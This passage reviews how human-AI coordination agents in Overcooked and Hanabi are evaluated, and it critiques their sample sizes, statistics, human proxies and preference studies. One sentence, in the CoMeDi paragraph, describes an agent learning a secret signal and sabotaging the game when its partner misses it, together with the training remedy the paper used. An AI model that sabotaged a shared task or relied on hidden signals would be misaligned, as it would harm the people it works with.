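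Carroll and colleagues also found in 2019 that people did better with the human-aware agent than with the population-based one. In 2021, people did equally well with both kinds of agent. Strouse and colleagues suggest that the earlier population, with only three agents, was too small to stay varied. If so, the 2019 study compared the human-aware agent with a weak version of population training.

### The methods that followed

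*Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced COLE, which adds agents to the pool of training partners one at a time. After each addition, the program calculates which members cooperate badly with the rest, and the next agent practises mostly with those.

In *PECAN*, Lou, Guo and colleagues (2023) made new partners by blending existing ones in random proportions. Their agent also uses earlier games to estimate its partner's skill and adjusts its play accordingly. They still call this zero-shot coordination because the agent's parameters stay fixed, but the agent benefits from having already played with the same person.

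*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh, 2023) introduced CoMeDi, a method that trains each new partner to score well with a copy of itself and badly with earlier partners, so that each would play differently. With these incentives alone, an agent can learn a secret signal, such as putting a plate in an odd place, and sabotage the game when its partner does not respond. CoMeDi therefore starts some practice games from positions that a mismatched pair created and rewards ordinary cooperation from there, so an agent that sabotages after a failed signal loses points in training.

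Two other studies mainly compared existing agents. *ZSC-Eval* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) retrained six published methods and a self-play agent to find out which simulated partners best predict results with people. *Who is Helping Whom?* (Biswas, Palod and colleagues, 2025) measured whether people and agents were actually working together. Both included Maximum Entropy Population-based training (MEP), which rewards training partners for behaving differently from one another, and Hidden-utility Self-Play (HSP), which gives training partners private likes and dislikes, such as an aversion to fetching dishes.

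| Study | People | Source | Agents they played with | Did the authors' own agent win? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carroll and colleagues (2019) | 60, with 41 games dropped | Mechanical Turk | one of three | yes overall |
| Strouse and colleagues (2021) | 114 | Prolific | all five | yes |
| Li and colleagues (2023) | 130 of 148 | university students | COLE and one of four rivals | in three of five kitchens |
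| Lou and colleagues (2023) | 15 | not stated | PECAN and MEP | yes |
| Sarkar and colleagues (2023) | 25 | not stated | four | yes |
| Wang and colleagues (2023) | 145 of 152 | university platform | all seven | had none |
| Biswas and colleagues (2025) | 31, after a pilot with 5 | university students | four existing methods | had none |

In every row where a team tested its own agent, that agent came first at least overall or in most kitchens. An exception outside the table is a 2025 experiment by Jha and colleagues, in which people scored higher with a rival method, E3T, than with the team's own agents. The wins are hard to interpret because each team chose and trained the rival agents itself, and because a method that loses to its rivals is less likely to be published.

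The studies differ considerably in which methods they compare against. Sarkar and colleagues compared CoMeDi with self-play, with a method that rewards different actions, and with CoMeDi without its remedy for sabotage, but not with Fictitious Co-Play. *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (You, Ha and colleagues, 2025) reports that an agent trained on 6,000 generated kitchens outperformed the alternatives with both human proxies and people. The alternatives were other ways of choosing practice kitchens, so the result does not show how the agent compares with COLE or PECAN.

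Lou and colleagues tested only PECAN and MEP with their 15 players. For the other methods, they reused scores from an earlier paper on MEP, arguing that the procedure was the same. But the players were different, so PECAN's lead over those methods could be due to Lou's players having more gaming experience.

Li and colleagues discarded 18 of their 148 participants for incomplete questionnaires or for ratings such as zero for everything. A participant who rated everything zero may have been careless, or may have had a very bad experience with both agents. Li and colleagues also used a human proxy to choose the balance between COLE's two training goals, then used the same proxy to compare COLE with other methods, so good results with that proxy are partly due to tuning.

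### When somebody else trains the agents

Three of the studies with people include COLE, Fictitious Co-Play and MEP, and two include HSP. All three studies used Counter Circuit, the kitchen where passing onions across the central counter saves time. The ranks below are based on scores with people and leave out the weaker rivals.

| Who ran the study | COLE | Fictitious Co-Play | HSP | MEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
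| Li and colleagues | 1 | behind COLE | not tested | behind COLE |
| Wang and colleagues | 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Biswas and colleagues | 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

The last two rows are in nearly opposite order, with a rank correlation of −0.8, where 1 means the same order and −1 the exact reverse. COLE moves from last place to first, and Fictitious Co-Play drops from second place to last.

The COLE that finished fourth was probably a weaker agent than the one that had won, which would partly explain the difference. Wang and colleagues built COLE with a simpler way of identifying the difficult partners, to save computing time. Li and colleagues had already compared their full version with a simplified one. In Counter Circuit, the full version averaged 82 points with a human proxy and the simplified one 58. In Coordination Ring, the averages were 129 and 98. Wang and colleagues are unlikely to have simplified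 COLE out of hostility to the method, since three people worked on both papers.

That explanation does not apply to Fictitious Co-Play, whose rank also changed. Chance in training may be part of the reason. Wang and colleagues tested seven methods, and each person played with seven agents in a kitchen, which suggests one agent per method. An unlucky training run could lower a method's rank by several places. The participants also differed in experience. In Wang and colleagues' study, 70 of the 145 had played the commercial game, while 23 of the 36 people Biswas and colleagues recruited were unfamiliar with it.

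The studies agree more on Coordination Ring, where MEP had the highest score with people in the studies by Li and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues. Li and colleagues attribute this to the MEP agent always going round the ring anticlockwise, which let people adapt easily by choosing the opposite direction. They treat players' high ratings of MEP as a misconception, but people did score more with it, and a predictable partner may be a good one in that kitchen.

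### Simulated partners as a guide to the ranking

Most research teams choose and tune their agents with simulated partners, so it matters whether those partners rank agents as people do. Wang and colleagues tested this for five of their seven agents. They used three kinds of simulated partner: a human proxy, a set of self-play agents, and partners of their own design. For the last kind, they trained up to 194 candidates with various preferences and picked up to 30 that call for different responses from a teammate.

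Self-play came last with people and with every kind of simulated partner, which may partly explain the encouraging rank correlations reported. The final column gives the correlation recalculated for the other four agents.

| Kitchen | Simulated partners | Correlation with ranking by people, five agents | Without self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | designed partners | 0.90 | 0.8 |
| Coordination Ring | human proxy | 0.90 | 0.8 |
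| Coordination Ring | self-play agents | 0.70 | 0.4 |
| Counter Circuit | designed partners | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Counter Circuit | human proxy | 0.60 | 0.2 |
| Counter Circuit | self-play agents | 0.10 | −0.8 |

Testing with any of the three kinds of partner can identify the poor agent. In Counter Circuit, the human proxy was of little use for choosing among the better agents, and the self-play agents were misleading. The designed partners did well in both kitchens, though a random ordering of four agents has a 1 in 24 chance of matching the human ordering exactly. The designed partners may also favour HSP because, as Wang and colleagues note, HSP builds its training partners in much the same way.

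The results from Biswas and colleagues are further evidence that rankings with a human proxy may not hold with people. In Counter Circuit, HSP scored highest with the proxy (160 points) and COLE tied for last (100), but with people COLE came first (76) and HSP third (41). In Forced Coordination, where neither cook can make soup alone, Fictitious Co-Play came last with both the proxy and people, but a different agent came first with each.

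### What small studies can settle

A study with 15 or 25 people is a cheap way to find out whether a method works at all outside simulation. If each person plays with both agents and their scores with the two agents correlate at 0.5, about 15 people are enough to detect a difference of 0.8 standard deviations, which is roughly the size of Fictitious Co-Play's lead over self-play. Detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two good methods requires about 200 people, more than any study in the table had.

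Small studies can also expose faults that an average score hides, and some of these faults are clear without hundreds of volunteers. Lou and colleagues deliberately blocked an agent's path to the onions in Cramped Room. The MEP agent stood still until the person moved, while the PECAN agent turned round and fetched onions from the other side. In Asymmetric Advantages, which has two pots, the MEP agent took 89% of its soups from the nearer one and served 6.75 dishes on average. The PECAN agent used both pots and served 12.25.

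Results from several laboratories also support the broad pattern. Self-play agents ranked last when paired with people in the studies by Strouse and colleagues at DeepMind, Sarkar and colleagues at Stanford, and Wang and colleagues in Shanghai, and Jha and colleagues found them worse than their own agents. These teams used different code, training methods and participants. However, not all the studies in this literature count as independent confirmations, because the COLE study and Wang and colleagues' study, two of the largest, recruited from universities, shared three authors and ran on versions of the same software.

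Claims that go beyond this pattern need more caution. Sarkar and colleagues report that people scored 3.68 on average with CoMeDi in Coordination Ring, against 2.08 with self-play, and that CoMeDi's lead over every rival agent was significant at p < 0.001. They also say that CoMeDi surpassed human-level performance, since people averaged only 3.25 with an expert human partner. The p-value for that comparison is 0.045, close enough to the 0.05 threshold that an identical study could easily fail to find a significant difference.

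### Points without teamwork

Even a reliable team score may not measure cooperation. In Counter Circuit, one cook can make and deliver soup while the other does nothing. A high score may come from an agent that does the work alone, from a person who makes up for a useless agent, or from two cooks who ignore each other.

Biswas and colleagues therefore counted how often one player's action enabled a later action by the other. If one cook puts an onion on the counter and the other picks it up, the two actions form a linked pair. A pair counts as constructive if the object contributes to a delivered soup and the players are not just passing it back and forth.

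In Counter Circuit, teams of COLE and a person averaged 76 points but only 1.9 constructive pairs per game. The other agents' teams averaged between 0.9 and 1.4 pairs. In Forced Coordination, team averages ranged from 7 to 12 pairs. The correlation between score and constructive pairs was 0.81 in Forced Coordination and 0.19 in Counter Circuit.

The first correlation is partly a result of the kitchen's layout, since every soup there requires the cooks to pass ingredients across. The second is more informative because it shows that, in a kitchen where cooperation is optional, the score is a poor measure of how much the players relied on each other.

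In Counter Circuit, people started more than half of the linked actions, for example by leaving an onion where the agent could take it, but the agents failed to follow up on 70% to 98% of these attempts to cooperate. To check whether clumsy human play was the cause, Biswas and colleagues also paired the agents with a simple program that kept placing onions on the counter. COLE and MEP still ignored most of the onions, while HSP and Fictitious Co-Play ignored all of them and scored zero.

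The measure can miss cooperation between two cooks who divide the kitchen sensibly and keep out of each other's way, because they may produce few linked pairs. A low count is therefore weak evidence of bad teamwork when the score is high. A solo baseline would help distinguish this division of work from bad teamwork, because a team that barely beats one person working alone has gained little from its second cook. Sarkar and colleagues include one in their results for Coordination Ring.

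Biswas and colleagues also tried adding a bonus for constructive pairs when training Fictitious Co-Play, MEP and HSP agents. The number of these pairs rose and scores stayed about the same, but their evidence comes from training curves rather than games with people.

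## Hanabi: a study of players' preferences and its larger follow-up

A team's score doesn't measure whether a person would want the same partner again. In a 2021 experiment with the card game Hanabi, 29 people scored about as well with a bot that had learned the game by trial and error as with one that followed hand-written rules, but they clearly preferred the rule-based bot. Other researchers have since cited this result as evidence that people prefer rule-based partners to learned ones. A 2025 study by the same laboratory, with 241 participants, contradicts that generalization, but it does not settle whether people would still prefer the original rule-based bot to the original learned one.

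### How the game works

Hanabi players build five stacks of cards, one for each colour, from 1 up to 5. They hold their cards facing outwards, so they see each other's cards but not their own. In the two-player version, each person holds five cards from a deck of 50. On each turn, a player can play a card, discard one, or use one of the team's eight hint tokens to point out every card of one colour or one number in the partner's hand. The team gets a token back when someone discards a card or completes a stack. The team loses one of its three lives when someone plays a card that doesn't fit, and the game ends when all three are gone. The score is usually the number of cards on the stacks, so the maximum is 25.

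Because hints are scarce, good players infer more from them than their literal meaning. Suppose the red stack has reached 1 and your partner points out a single red card in your hand. It could be any red card, but your partner is unlikely to use a hint token on a useless one, so it is probably the red 2, and you play it. If your partner only meant to stop you from discarding the red 5, you lose a life.

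In *The Convention Gap*, Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026) measured how much this kind of inference helps. They analysed 9,017 plays by people on an online Hanabi site whose community publishes its own conventions. Based only on the literal hints and the visible cards, the expected failure rate was 31.4%, but only 5.3% of the plays failed.

Some researchers set the score to zero if the team loses its third life, which can change a comparison. In older recordings of people playing with rule-based bots, the average score was 12.1 with ordinary scoring and 7.2 with this stricter scoring. The human-AI teams did worse than Fukushima and colleagues' simulated bot teams only under the stricter scoring.

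### Twenty-nine people and two bots

In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021) expected people to score higher with a learned bot than with a rule-based one, and to like it better. They chose SmartBot, written by Arthur O'Dwyer, as the rule-based bot and Other-Play as the learned one. SmartBot averaged 23.0 points with copies of itself, and Other-Play had the best published cross-play score, 22.5.

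Hu and colleagues had designed Other-Play to work with unfamiliar partners. During training, the program relabels the colours differently for the two players, so they can't develop a private code, such as red meaning "play your newest card". In a small test they ran, people who knew the game but were not experts averaged 15.8 points with Other-Play and 9.2 with a self-play agent. The test used only two shuffled decks and one game per agent, but its result agrees with the *Overcooked* evidence that ordinary self-play produces poor partners for people.

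Each of the 29 participants in the 2021 study played a practice game, then three games with one bot and three with the other. The study was single-blind, so participants didn't know which bot they were playing with, and the researchers balanced the order of the bots. Nineteen participants rated their Hanabi experience 6 or 7 out of 7. Everyone received a $10 gift card, and the top scorer got another $50, which gave participants an incentive to score well.

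The scores with the two bots did not differ significantly (p = 0.709). Siu and colleagues conclude that the scores were similar, but a study of this size could easily have missed a modest difference. Ten of the 29 people had totals with the two bots that differed by at least 17 points over three games, and the largest difference was 57. If these differences follow a bell curve centred near zero, their standard deviation is about 18 points, or 6 points per game. The standard error of the average difference is then

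6 / √29 ≈ 1.1 points per game.

By this rough estimate, the study would probably have missed a true difference of 2 points per game in either direction. Scores also rose from the first three games to the last three (p = 0.009), so people were still learning when the experiment ended.

### Higher scores with the less popular bot

The evidence on preferences is much stronger. After all the games, participants compared the two bots on eight questions, including which one they preferred, trusted more, understood better and considered the better player. They favoured SmartBot by a statistically significant margin on every question except the one about mental workload, even after a correction for asking several questions. Each person answered each question once, so repeated measurements do not inflate the result.

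Some people preferred SmartBot even though they had scored far more points with Other-Play. Siu and colleagues describe the three participants who reached 24 points in a game with Other-Play, and the participant with the highest total across both bots:

| Participant | Three games with Other-Play | Three games with SmartBot | Preferred bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 57 | 28 | SmartBot, strongest possible rating |
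| 19 | 68 | 48 | SmartBot, strongest possible rating |
| 20 | 70 | 35 | SmartBot, strongest possible rating |
| 2 | 68 | 54 | SmartBot, 6 on a scale of 1 to 7 |

These are selected cases, but they show that people don't always prefer the partner they score higher with. Participants' comments suggest that Other-Play frustrated them by ignoring hints. One complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away." Some participants gave up on working with the bot, which may explain the workload result, since people who stop trying to cooperate have less to think about.

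Agents trained with Other-Play also still use some private conventions. Hu and colleagues found that some of them use a colour hint to tell the partner to discard the fifth card. A person who has never seen this convention will naturally assume the hint is about the cards it identifies.

MIT Lincoln Laboratory reported in its own article on the study that people "consistently hated" playing with the learned bot and that all 29 participants clearly preferred the rule-based one. The paper makes the weaker claim that the group's preference was statistically significant. It still concludes that even the best learned agents largely fail to convince people that they are good teammates, although the experiment tested only one such agent. In 2026, Fukushima and colleagues still cite the result as a general finding that people preferred rule-based agents over learned ones.

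### Eight bots and 241 people

Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025), in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, tested a wider range of partners to learn which properties of a bot, measurable without human players, predict whether people will like it. Their analysis covers 241 people, who each played four games with each of two bots from a set of eight. The researchers discarded the first game with each bot, which reduces the influence of early confusion but also removes the only game with a completely unfamiliar partner.

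Team scores were a poor predictor of how people rated the teamwork. Without the bot that played at random, the correlation between the two was 0.20, so differences in score account for about 4% of the variation in ratings. Leaving out the random bot is sensible because a partner that is terrible in every respect can create a strong correlation on its own.

The 2021 study also found a weak link between scores and opinions. Scores correlated at about 0.28 with agreement that the team was playing well and that the game had gone well, although both statements are closer to the score than a question about teamwork is. This weak link is probably the best-supported finding from the two experiments, since it appears in both and the second had about eight times as many people, but independent laboratories have yet to repeat it with the same bots.

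The 2025 ratings also contradict the idea that people dislike partners simply because they are learned. Agents trained by Off-Belief Learning, a reinforcement-learning method that limits what an agent infers from its partner's past moves, were among the best-rated bots. A first-level agent learns to interpret those moves as if the partner had chosen them at random, so it takes a hint that a card is red to mean little more than that. A second-level agent interprets moves as if a first-level agent had made them, and so on.

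Fukushima and colleagues show how this changes play. They ran the publicly available agents with copies of themselves and calculated the risk of each play from the literal hints and visible cards:

| Off-Belief level | Risk according to literal hints | Plays that failed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.8% | 6.3% |
| 2 | 15.4% | 3.0% |
| 3 | 19.1% | 2.2% |
| 4 | 22.3% | 2.5% |
| 5 | 24.1% | 2.4% |

The first-level agent mostly plays cards that the hints have shown to be safe. Higher-level agents seem to take greater risks but fail less often, because they also account for why their partner chose a hint. Their conventions build step by step on the literal meanings of hints, and people may find such conventions easier to follow than arbitrary ones. That would explain the good ratings, but these experiments do not test it.

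### Differences among rule-based and learned bots

Rule-based bots also vary widely as partners. In the older recordings that Fukushima and colleagues reanalysed, 228 people played with rule-based bots, and the software chose one of three bots at random for each game. With Outer, which doesn't reason about the intentions behind hints, 34.4% of people's plays failed. With Intentional, which chooses hints according to what it wants the person to do, 17.6% failed. Average scores by the stricter count were 2.9 with Outer and 12.1 with Intentional. Two enthusiasts supplied more than half of the plays, but when each person was given equal weight, people still gained less from Outer's hints beyond their literal content.

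A more recent experiment at first seems to support the general reading of the 2021 result. Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork*, had 94 students play two games each with another person, a rule-based bot called Piers and a learned bot called Rainbow. On a scale from 1 to 6, the students rated the human partner's cooperativeness at 4.1, Piers's at 3.7 and Rainbow's at 2.4. The two bots' ratings differed by about 1.2 standard deviations, far too much to be due to chance in a study of this size.

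But Rainbow had learned the game by playing only with Piers. Attig and colleagues point out that this kind of training typically makes an agent a bad partner for anyone else. The study is a conceptual replication of the claim that people can strongly prefer a rule-based bot to a learned one. It doesn't test learned bots designed for unfamiliar partners, such as Other-Play or the Off-Belief agents.

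### Did the follow-up confirm the original preference?

In their 2025 paper, Siu and colleagues describe the ratings of SmartBot and Other-Play as "comparable" and say that this confirms their earlier results. In the 2021 study, however, the two bots had comparable scores, but people clearly preferred SmartBot. Elsewhere in the 2025 paper, they write that the Other-Play bot had "poor human ratings". Both descriptions can be true only if SmartBot's ratings were also poor, which would be a new finding rather than a confirmation of the earlier results.

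The two studies also differ in ways that make a direct comparison difficult:

| | 2021 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the Other-Play version | OP+SAD+AUX | OP+Aux |
| Games per bot in the analysis | three | three, after one discarded game |
| People who played with both bots | 29 | about nine or fewer, if all pairs of bots were equally common |
| Evidence on SmartBot against Other-Play | direct comparisons favour SmartBot | "comparable" ratings; choices between pairs of bots appear only in a figure |

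AUX is an extra training task in which the agent learns to predict facts about its own cards. SAD shows an agent, during training, both the move its partner made and the move its partner considered best. If the 2025 name is exact, that agent trained without SAD and may have learned different conventions, but if the name is an abbreviation, it may be the same agent.

The results also depend on how players are asked. The clear preference in 2021 came from asking people to compare the bots directly. Their separate ratings after each game were less clear-cut. On five of the twelve statements, the difference between the bots depended on the player's experience, with novices rating the two about the same. Similar average ratings in 2025 therefore don't rule out a preference for SmartBot among people who had played with both.

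A head-to-head comparison would settle the question, but the 2025 design assigns very few people to each pair of bots. Eight bots form 28 pairs, so dividing the 241 people evenly would put eight or nine in each pair. The researchers added the Other-Play bot late and it had the fewest players, so its pairs were probably smaller. Even if seven of eight people had chosen SmartBot, the result would not have been statistically significant (p = 0.07).

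Comparing the average ratings uses more people, about 60 per bot if the numbers were equal. With two groups of 60, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.5 standard deviations. With fewer Other-Play players, the difference would have to be larger. Players could therefore have moderately preferred either bot even though the ratings were "comparable". The larger study neither confirms nor refutes the 2021 preference for SmartBot, which remains a clear result from one small study.

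### Hundreds of ratings, but only eight bots

The 2025 study mainly aimed to predict people's ratings of bots from the bots' properties. Siu and colleagues report that the team's final score predicts preferences less well than several measures that require no human players, such as the diversity of a bot's actions and how well it plays with other bots. If this holds for new bots, developers could screen bots before recruiting human players.

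The p-values for these correlations are very small, but they come from hundreds of ratings in which each bot has only one value for each measure. Everyone who played with SmartBot, for example, rated a bot with the same cross-play score. However many people take part, a measure has at most eight distinct values, or seven without the random bot. The bots are a sample, just as the people are, so the number of bots limits what the study can show about bots in general.

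To see how misleading the p-values can be, suppose someone gives each of the eight bots a random number. There is about a one-in-five chance that these numbers will correlate at 0.5 or more, positively or negatively, with the bots' average ratings. If differences between bots account for a quarter of the variation in individual ratings, a correlation of 0.5 with the averages becomes 0.25 with the individual ratings. Across 480 ratings, an analysis that treats each one as independent then gives a p-value below one in ten million. That is strong evidence that these eight bots received different ratings, but the random numbers would be useless for predicting how people will rate a ninth bot.

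With one average rating per bot, a correlation across eight bots must exceed about 0.71 to be significant at the 5% level, or 0.75 across seven. With 30 bots, 0.36 would be enough. Testing several measures also makes it more likely that one will pass by chance. The proposed predictors are therefore worth testing on new bots, but they are not yet a reliable way to choose a bot to play with people.

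The correlation between team score and ratings is less vulnerable to this problem because scores vary from person to person even with the same bot. The well-rated Off-Belief agents are also counterexamples to the claim that people always dislike learned partners. But to show that Off-Belief Learning generally produces well-liked partners, researchers would have to test agents from many separate training runs.

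## Hanabi: beginners, experts and programs that imitate them

When different people do best with different partners, an average over all participants can hide this. In a 2022 experiment with Hanabi, beginners scored higher with an AI agent than with a human expert, while experts scored higher with other experts. Tests of game-playing agents that use programs in place of people have the same problem, because each program imitates the particular players whose games it learned from.

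### An agent trained on 240,000 human games

Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, developed the agent, called piKL3, at Meta. They wanted a partner that plays well but rarely makes moves a person would find strange. (Hengyuan Hu, the first author, had also led the work on Other-Play.)

They began with roughly 240,000 two-player games from BoardGameArena, a website for board games, and trained a clone on them. They then used a search program to improve on the clone. Before each move, the program simulates how the game might continue after each legal option and gives every option a weight:

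weight = probability that the clone would choose the move × exp(expected score / λ)

When λ is 10, a move expected to earn one extra point gets only about 10% more weight, so the program mostly imitates people. When λ is 1, the same move gets 2.7 times the weight, and the program plays to score points. Hu and colleagues generated 250,000 games with various values of λ and trained a new model on them that could imitate players of different strengths. This model averaged between 21.8 and 22.7 points when playing with copies of itself, compared with 19.7 for the original clone.

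piKL3 practised with the new model, with a small penalty for moves that people rarely make. In live games it also searches before each move, mainly to avoid disastrous mistakes in situations that its training did not cover. The baseline agent in the experiments followed the recipe of the 2019 *Overcooked* study and practised with the plain clone.

### Fifty-six testers and three partners

The researchers recruited 56 testers through Reddit, Twitter, Facebook advertisements, the BoardGameArena forum and two Discord channels for enthusiasts. Each tester played one game with piKL3, one with the baseline agent and one with a human expert, in random order. The experts came from a well-known Discord group and had each played for more than 500 hours. Everyone had a random username, chat was off, and the agents paused before moving, so testers could not easily tell which partner was human. A team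 that lost its third life scored 0.

The table shows average scores and standard errors by the testers' own description of their skill.

| Testers | With a human expert | With the baseline agent | With piKL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 56 | 14.54 ± 1.47 | 16.73 ± 1.27 | 17.18 ± 1.28 |
| 2 newcomers | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 10.00 ± 7.07 |
| 17 beginners | 9.12 ± 2.65 | 14.82 ± 2.42 | 14.47 ± 2.63 |
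| 23 intermediate players | 14.57 ± 2.27 | 19.48 ± 1.64 | 18.52 ± 1.79 |
| 14 experts | 23.14 ± 0.60 | 16.93 ± 2.41 | 19.29 ± 2.14 |

In the abstract, Hu and colleagues write that piKL3 "out-performs experts" as a partner for a diverse group of players. Its lead over all 56 testers is 2.64 points. If the two sets of games were independent, the standard error of that difference would be

√(1.47² + 1.28²) ≈ 1.95 points,

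which gives p ≈ 0.18. But the same testers played with both partners, so a paired test might give a smaller standard error. The paper does not report one. For the lead to reach significance, testers' scores with the expert and with piKL3 would have to correlate at about 0.55. That seems unlikely when each score comes from a single game with its own shuffle. The differences between the four skill groups, by themselves, produce a correlation of only about 0.12.

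The evidence that the result depends on the tester's skill is considerably stronger than the evidence for the headline. The 42 non-expert testers averaged 4.8 points more with piKL3 than with human experts (16.5 against 11.7), while the 14 expert testers averaged 3.9 points less with piKL3 than with other experts. These two effects differ by about 8.7 points, with a standard error of about 3.3 (p ≈ 0.01), even if the calculation ignores the pairing. This comparison was chosen after seeing the results, so it needs replication.

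Hu and colleagues suggest that experts do well together because their community has settled on a few well-known sets of conventions. A beginner who does not know them may misread an expert's hints and waste lives. The scores fit this explanation. Judging by the averages and standard errors, beginners probably lost nine or ten of their 17 games with human experts but only five or six with piKL3, and the games they survived probably ended with roughly 20 points with either partner. So most of the agent's advantage with beginners seems to come from avoiding a third mistake, and it might shrink if lost games kept the points scored before that mistake.

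The experts also played without their usual preparation. According to Hu and colleagues, advanced players seldom choose the standard two-player version and mostly play with people they know, so they can discuss strategy. The study paid them for their time, not for points. The average of 14.54 measures how well experts do with anonymous strangers under those conditions, which is a fair test of zero-shot coordination but not of the best an expert can do for a beginner.

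The first experiment provides little evidence on whether piKL3 improves on the simpler baseline agent. Over 56 games, piKL3 scored 25 more points in total, and 20 of those came from a single game with a newcomer.

### Experts in repeated games

In a second experiment, experts alternated between the two agents for up to 20 games each. They knew which agent they were playing with and earned $0.60 per point. They averaged 22.23 points in 113 games with piKL3 and 21.21 in 111 games with the baseline agent. They got a perfect 25 in 31.9% of the piKL3 games and 22.5% of the baseline games.

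In the abstract, Hu and colleagues state that piKL3 "beats" the baseline agent in this experiment. They are more careful in the results section, where they report p = 0.097 for the average score and p = 0.058 for perfect games, and call both results "strongly suggestive". These p-values appear to be one-sided, so they count only chance differences in piKL3's favour. The usual two-sided test gives about 0.19 and 0.12.

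The calculation also seems to treat the 224 games as independent, although they could have come from as few as 12 people. If piKL3's true lead is one point, a study would need more than 500 independent games with each agent to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

Experts scored about three points more with piKL3 in this experiment than in the single games of the first. Learning piKL3's habits may explain the difference, but these experts also knew that their partner was an AI, were paid for each point and may not have been the same people as in the first experiment.

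### Whose games count as human play?

Researchers have trained programs to imitate people using very different collections of Hanabi games. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) collected 147,621 games for *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, the largest project after Meta's. The games come from hanab.live, a site for enthusiasts, and the players follow the H-group conventions, a published system for choosing and interpreting hints. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) analysed a much smaller sample from the same site.

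| Two-player games | Number | Which games | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoardGameArena, Meta's training set | about 235,000 | all games from one period | 15.9 |
| hanab.live, sample analysed by Fukushima and Puphal | 425 | recent completed games, with bots screened out | 18.5 |
| hanab.live, full challenge collection | 101,096 | H-group games, lowest score 1 | 23.1 |
| hanab.live, part released to the public | 1,858 | lowest score 13 | 23.4 |

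The BoardGameArena average counts every lost game as 0. Dizdarević and colleagues use the same scoring rule, but the lowest score in their full two-player collection is 1, so the collection contains no lost games. The gap between 15.9 and 23.4 is therefore not due to skill alone.

The middle sample shows how much this can matter. Of its 425 games, 338 reached at least 13 points, the lowest score in the released data. If the other 87 all counted as 0, the 338 games would average

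18.52 × 425 / 338 ≈ 23.3 points,

almost exactly the average of the released games. Leaving out bad games could thus explain nearly all of the difference between two collections from the same site.

Some supposedly human games also include bots. When Fukushima and colleagues assembled the middle sample, they found a verified bot in 457 of 1,055 completed games and removed those games. Outsiders cannot run the same check on the released challenge data because it has no player identifiers.

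### How the challenge's proxies work

Dizdarević and colleagues used their collection to build four human proxies, two each for the two-player and three-player games. They started with clones, which often fail in unfamiliar situations. Playing with copies of themselves, the two-player clones lost 11% and 18% of their games, and the three-player clones lost 76% and 66%.

The researchers then let each clone improve through self-play while penalising it for drifting away from human habits. The training program minimised

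(1 − w) × self-play loss + w × distance from the clone

The distance measures how much the proxy's probabilities for each move differ from the original clone's. With w set to 0.3 and 0.2, the two-player proxies averaged 22.6 and 23.0 points when playing with copies of themselves and lost at most one game in a thousand. In a separate test, the researchers removed the penalty by setting w to 0. The program then correctly predicted only 33% of human moves, down from 67%, and coordinated poorly with the clone it had started from.

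These proxies rest on far more data than the 2019 *Overcooked* proxy, and Dizdarević and colleagues checked them more thoroughly. In games that the clones had not trained on, the two-player proxies' first choice matched the human move 63% of the time, and the human move was among their top four options 95% of the time. With a hint token available, they gave hints on 45% and 48% of turns, compared with 47% for people. They played cards with about as much information as people did, and they scored well when playing with the clones. The researchers also reviewed every move in one game and judged that 58 of the 66 followed the conventions.

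These checks are good evidence that the proxies resemble H-group players when their partner also plays that way. They are weaker evidence of how a proxy responds to an unfamiliar AI agent, because the human players and the clones in the tests shared conventions. One annotated game is also too small a sample to find rare faults.

Clones seem to be weakest at rare moves. Fukushima and Puphal trained a plain clone on 1,700 of the released two-player games and compared the failure rate of plays with the risk implied by literal hints and visible cards. After a colour hint about a card, the clone played that card about as successfully as strong AI agents do. But it did not reproduce an indirect human convention, in which a player gives a colour hint about one card to get the partner to play a different one. In such situations, people's plays failed 61 percentage points less often than the literal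 risk implied. The clone's plays failed about 6 points more often than that risk, although the margin of error was wide.

This result may exaggerate the clone's weakness. The clone played with an Off-Belief agent, which seldom uses the indirect convention, so a person who interpreted the agent's hints by that convention would also have made mistakes. Fukushima and Puphal did not test the challenge's own proxies, which learned from about 60 times as many two-player games and then improved through self-play. They found that clones of an AI agent kept more of the agent's conventions when trained on more data.

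### One registered attempt of 1,000 games

In several *Overcooked* studies, researchers could tune an agent with the same proxy later used to evaluate it. The challenge makes this much harder. Dizdarević and colleagues keep the proxies and most of the human games private, and agents connect to the proxies over the internet. A team must register its evaluation in advance and then receives a key for one run of 1,000 games in each version of Hanabi. The results go on a public leaderboard.

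The first two-player results were as follows.

| Agent | Average with the proxies | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Off-Belief Learning | 21.0 | 22 |
| Agent trained with a clone of the released games | 19.4 | 20 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 14.0 | 16 |
| Other-Play | 13.9 | 19 |
| Ordinary self-play | 10.2 | 14 |
| The proxies with each other | 22.8 | 23 |

Off-Belief Learning ranked first without using any human data. Fictitious Co-Play, which had clearly beaten its rivals when playing with people in *Overcooked*, scored about the same on average as Other-Play, but their medians differed. Half of Other-Play's games reached at least 19 points, but its average was much lower because it did very badly in many of the others.

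Dizdarević and colleagues trained only one Fictitious Co-Play agent and one self-play agent, and a later comparison suggests that the choice of agent matters. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) tested two implementations of Off-Belief Learning with the proxies. Agents from the original implementation averaged 19.7 points. Agents from a newer one, trained to a higher level, averaged 14.9, which is close to Fictitious Co-Play's score on the leaderboard.

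### Do the scores carry over to people?

The challenge lets another team use exactly the same partners years later, which human studies rarely allow. But if the proxies differ from people in some important way, every repetition will reproduce the same error. Dizdarević and colleagues acknowledge that the "ultimate validation of our human proxy agents requires direct human-AI play" and leave that experiment to future work.

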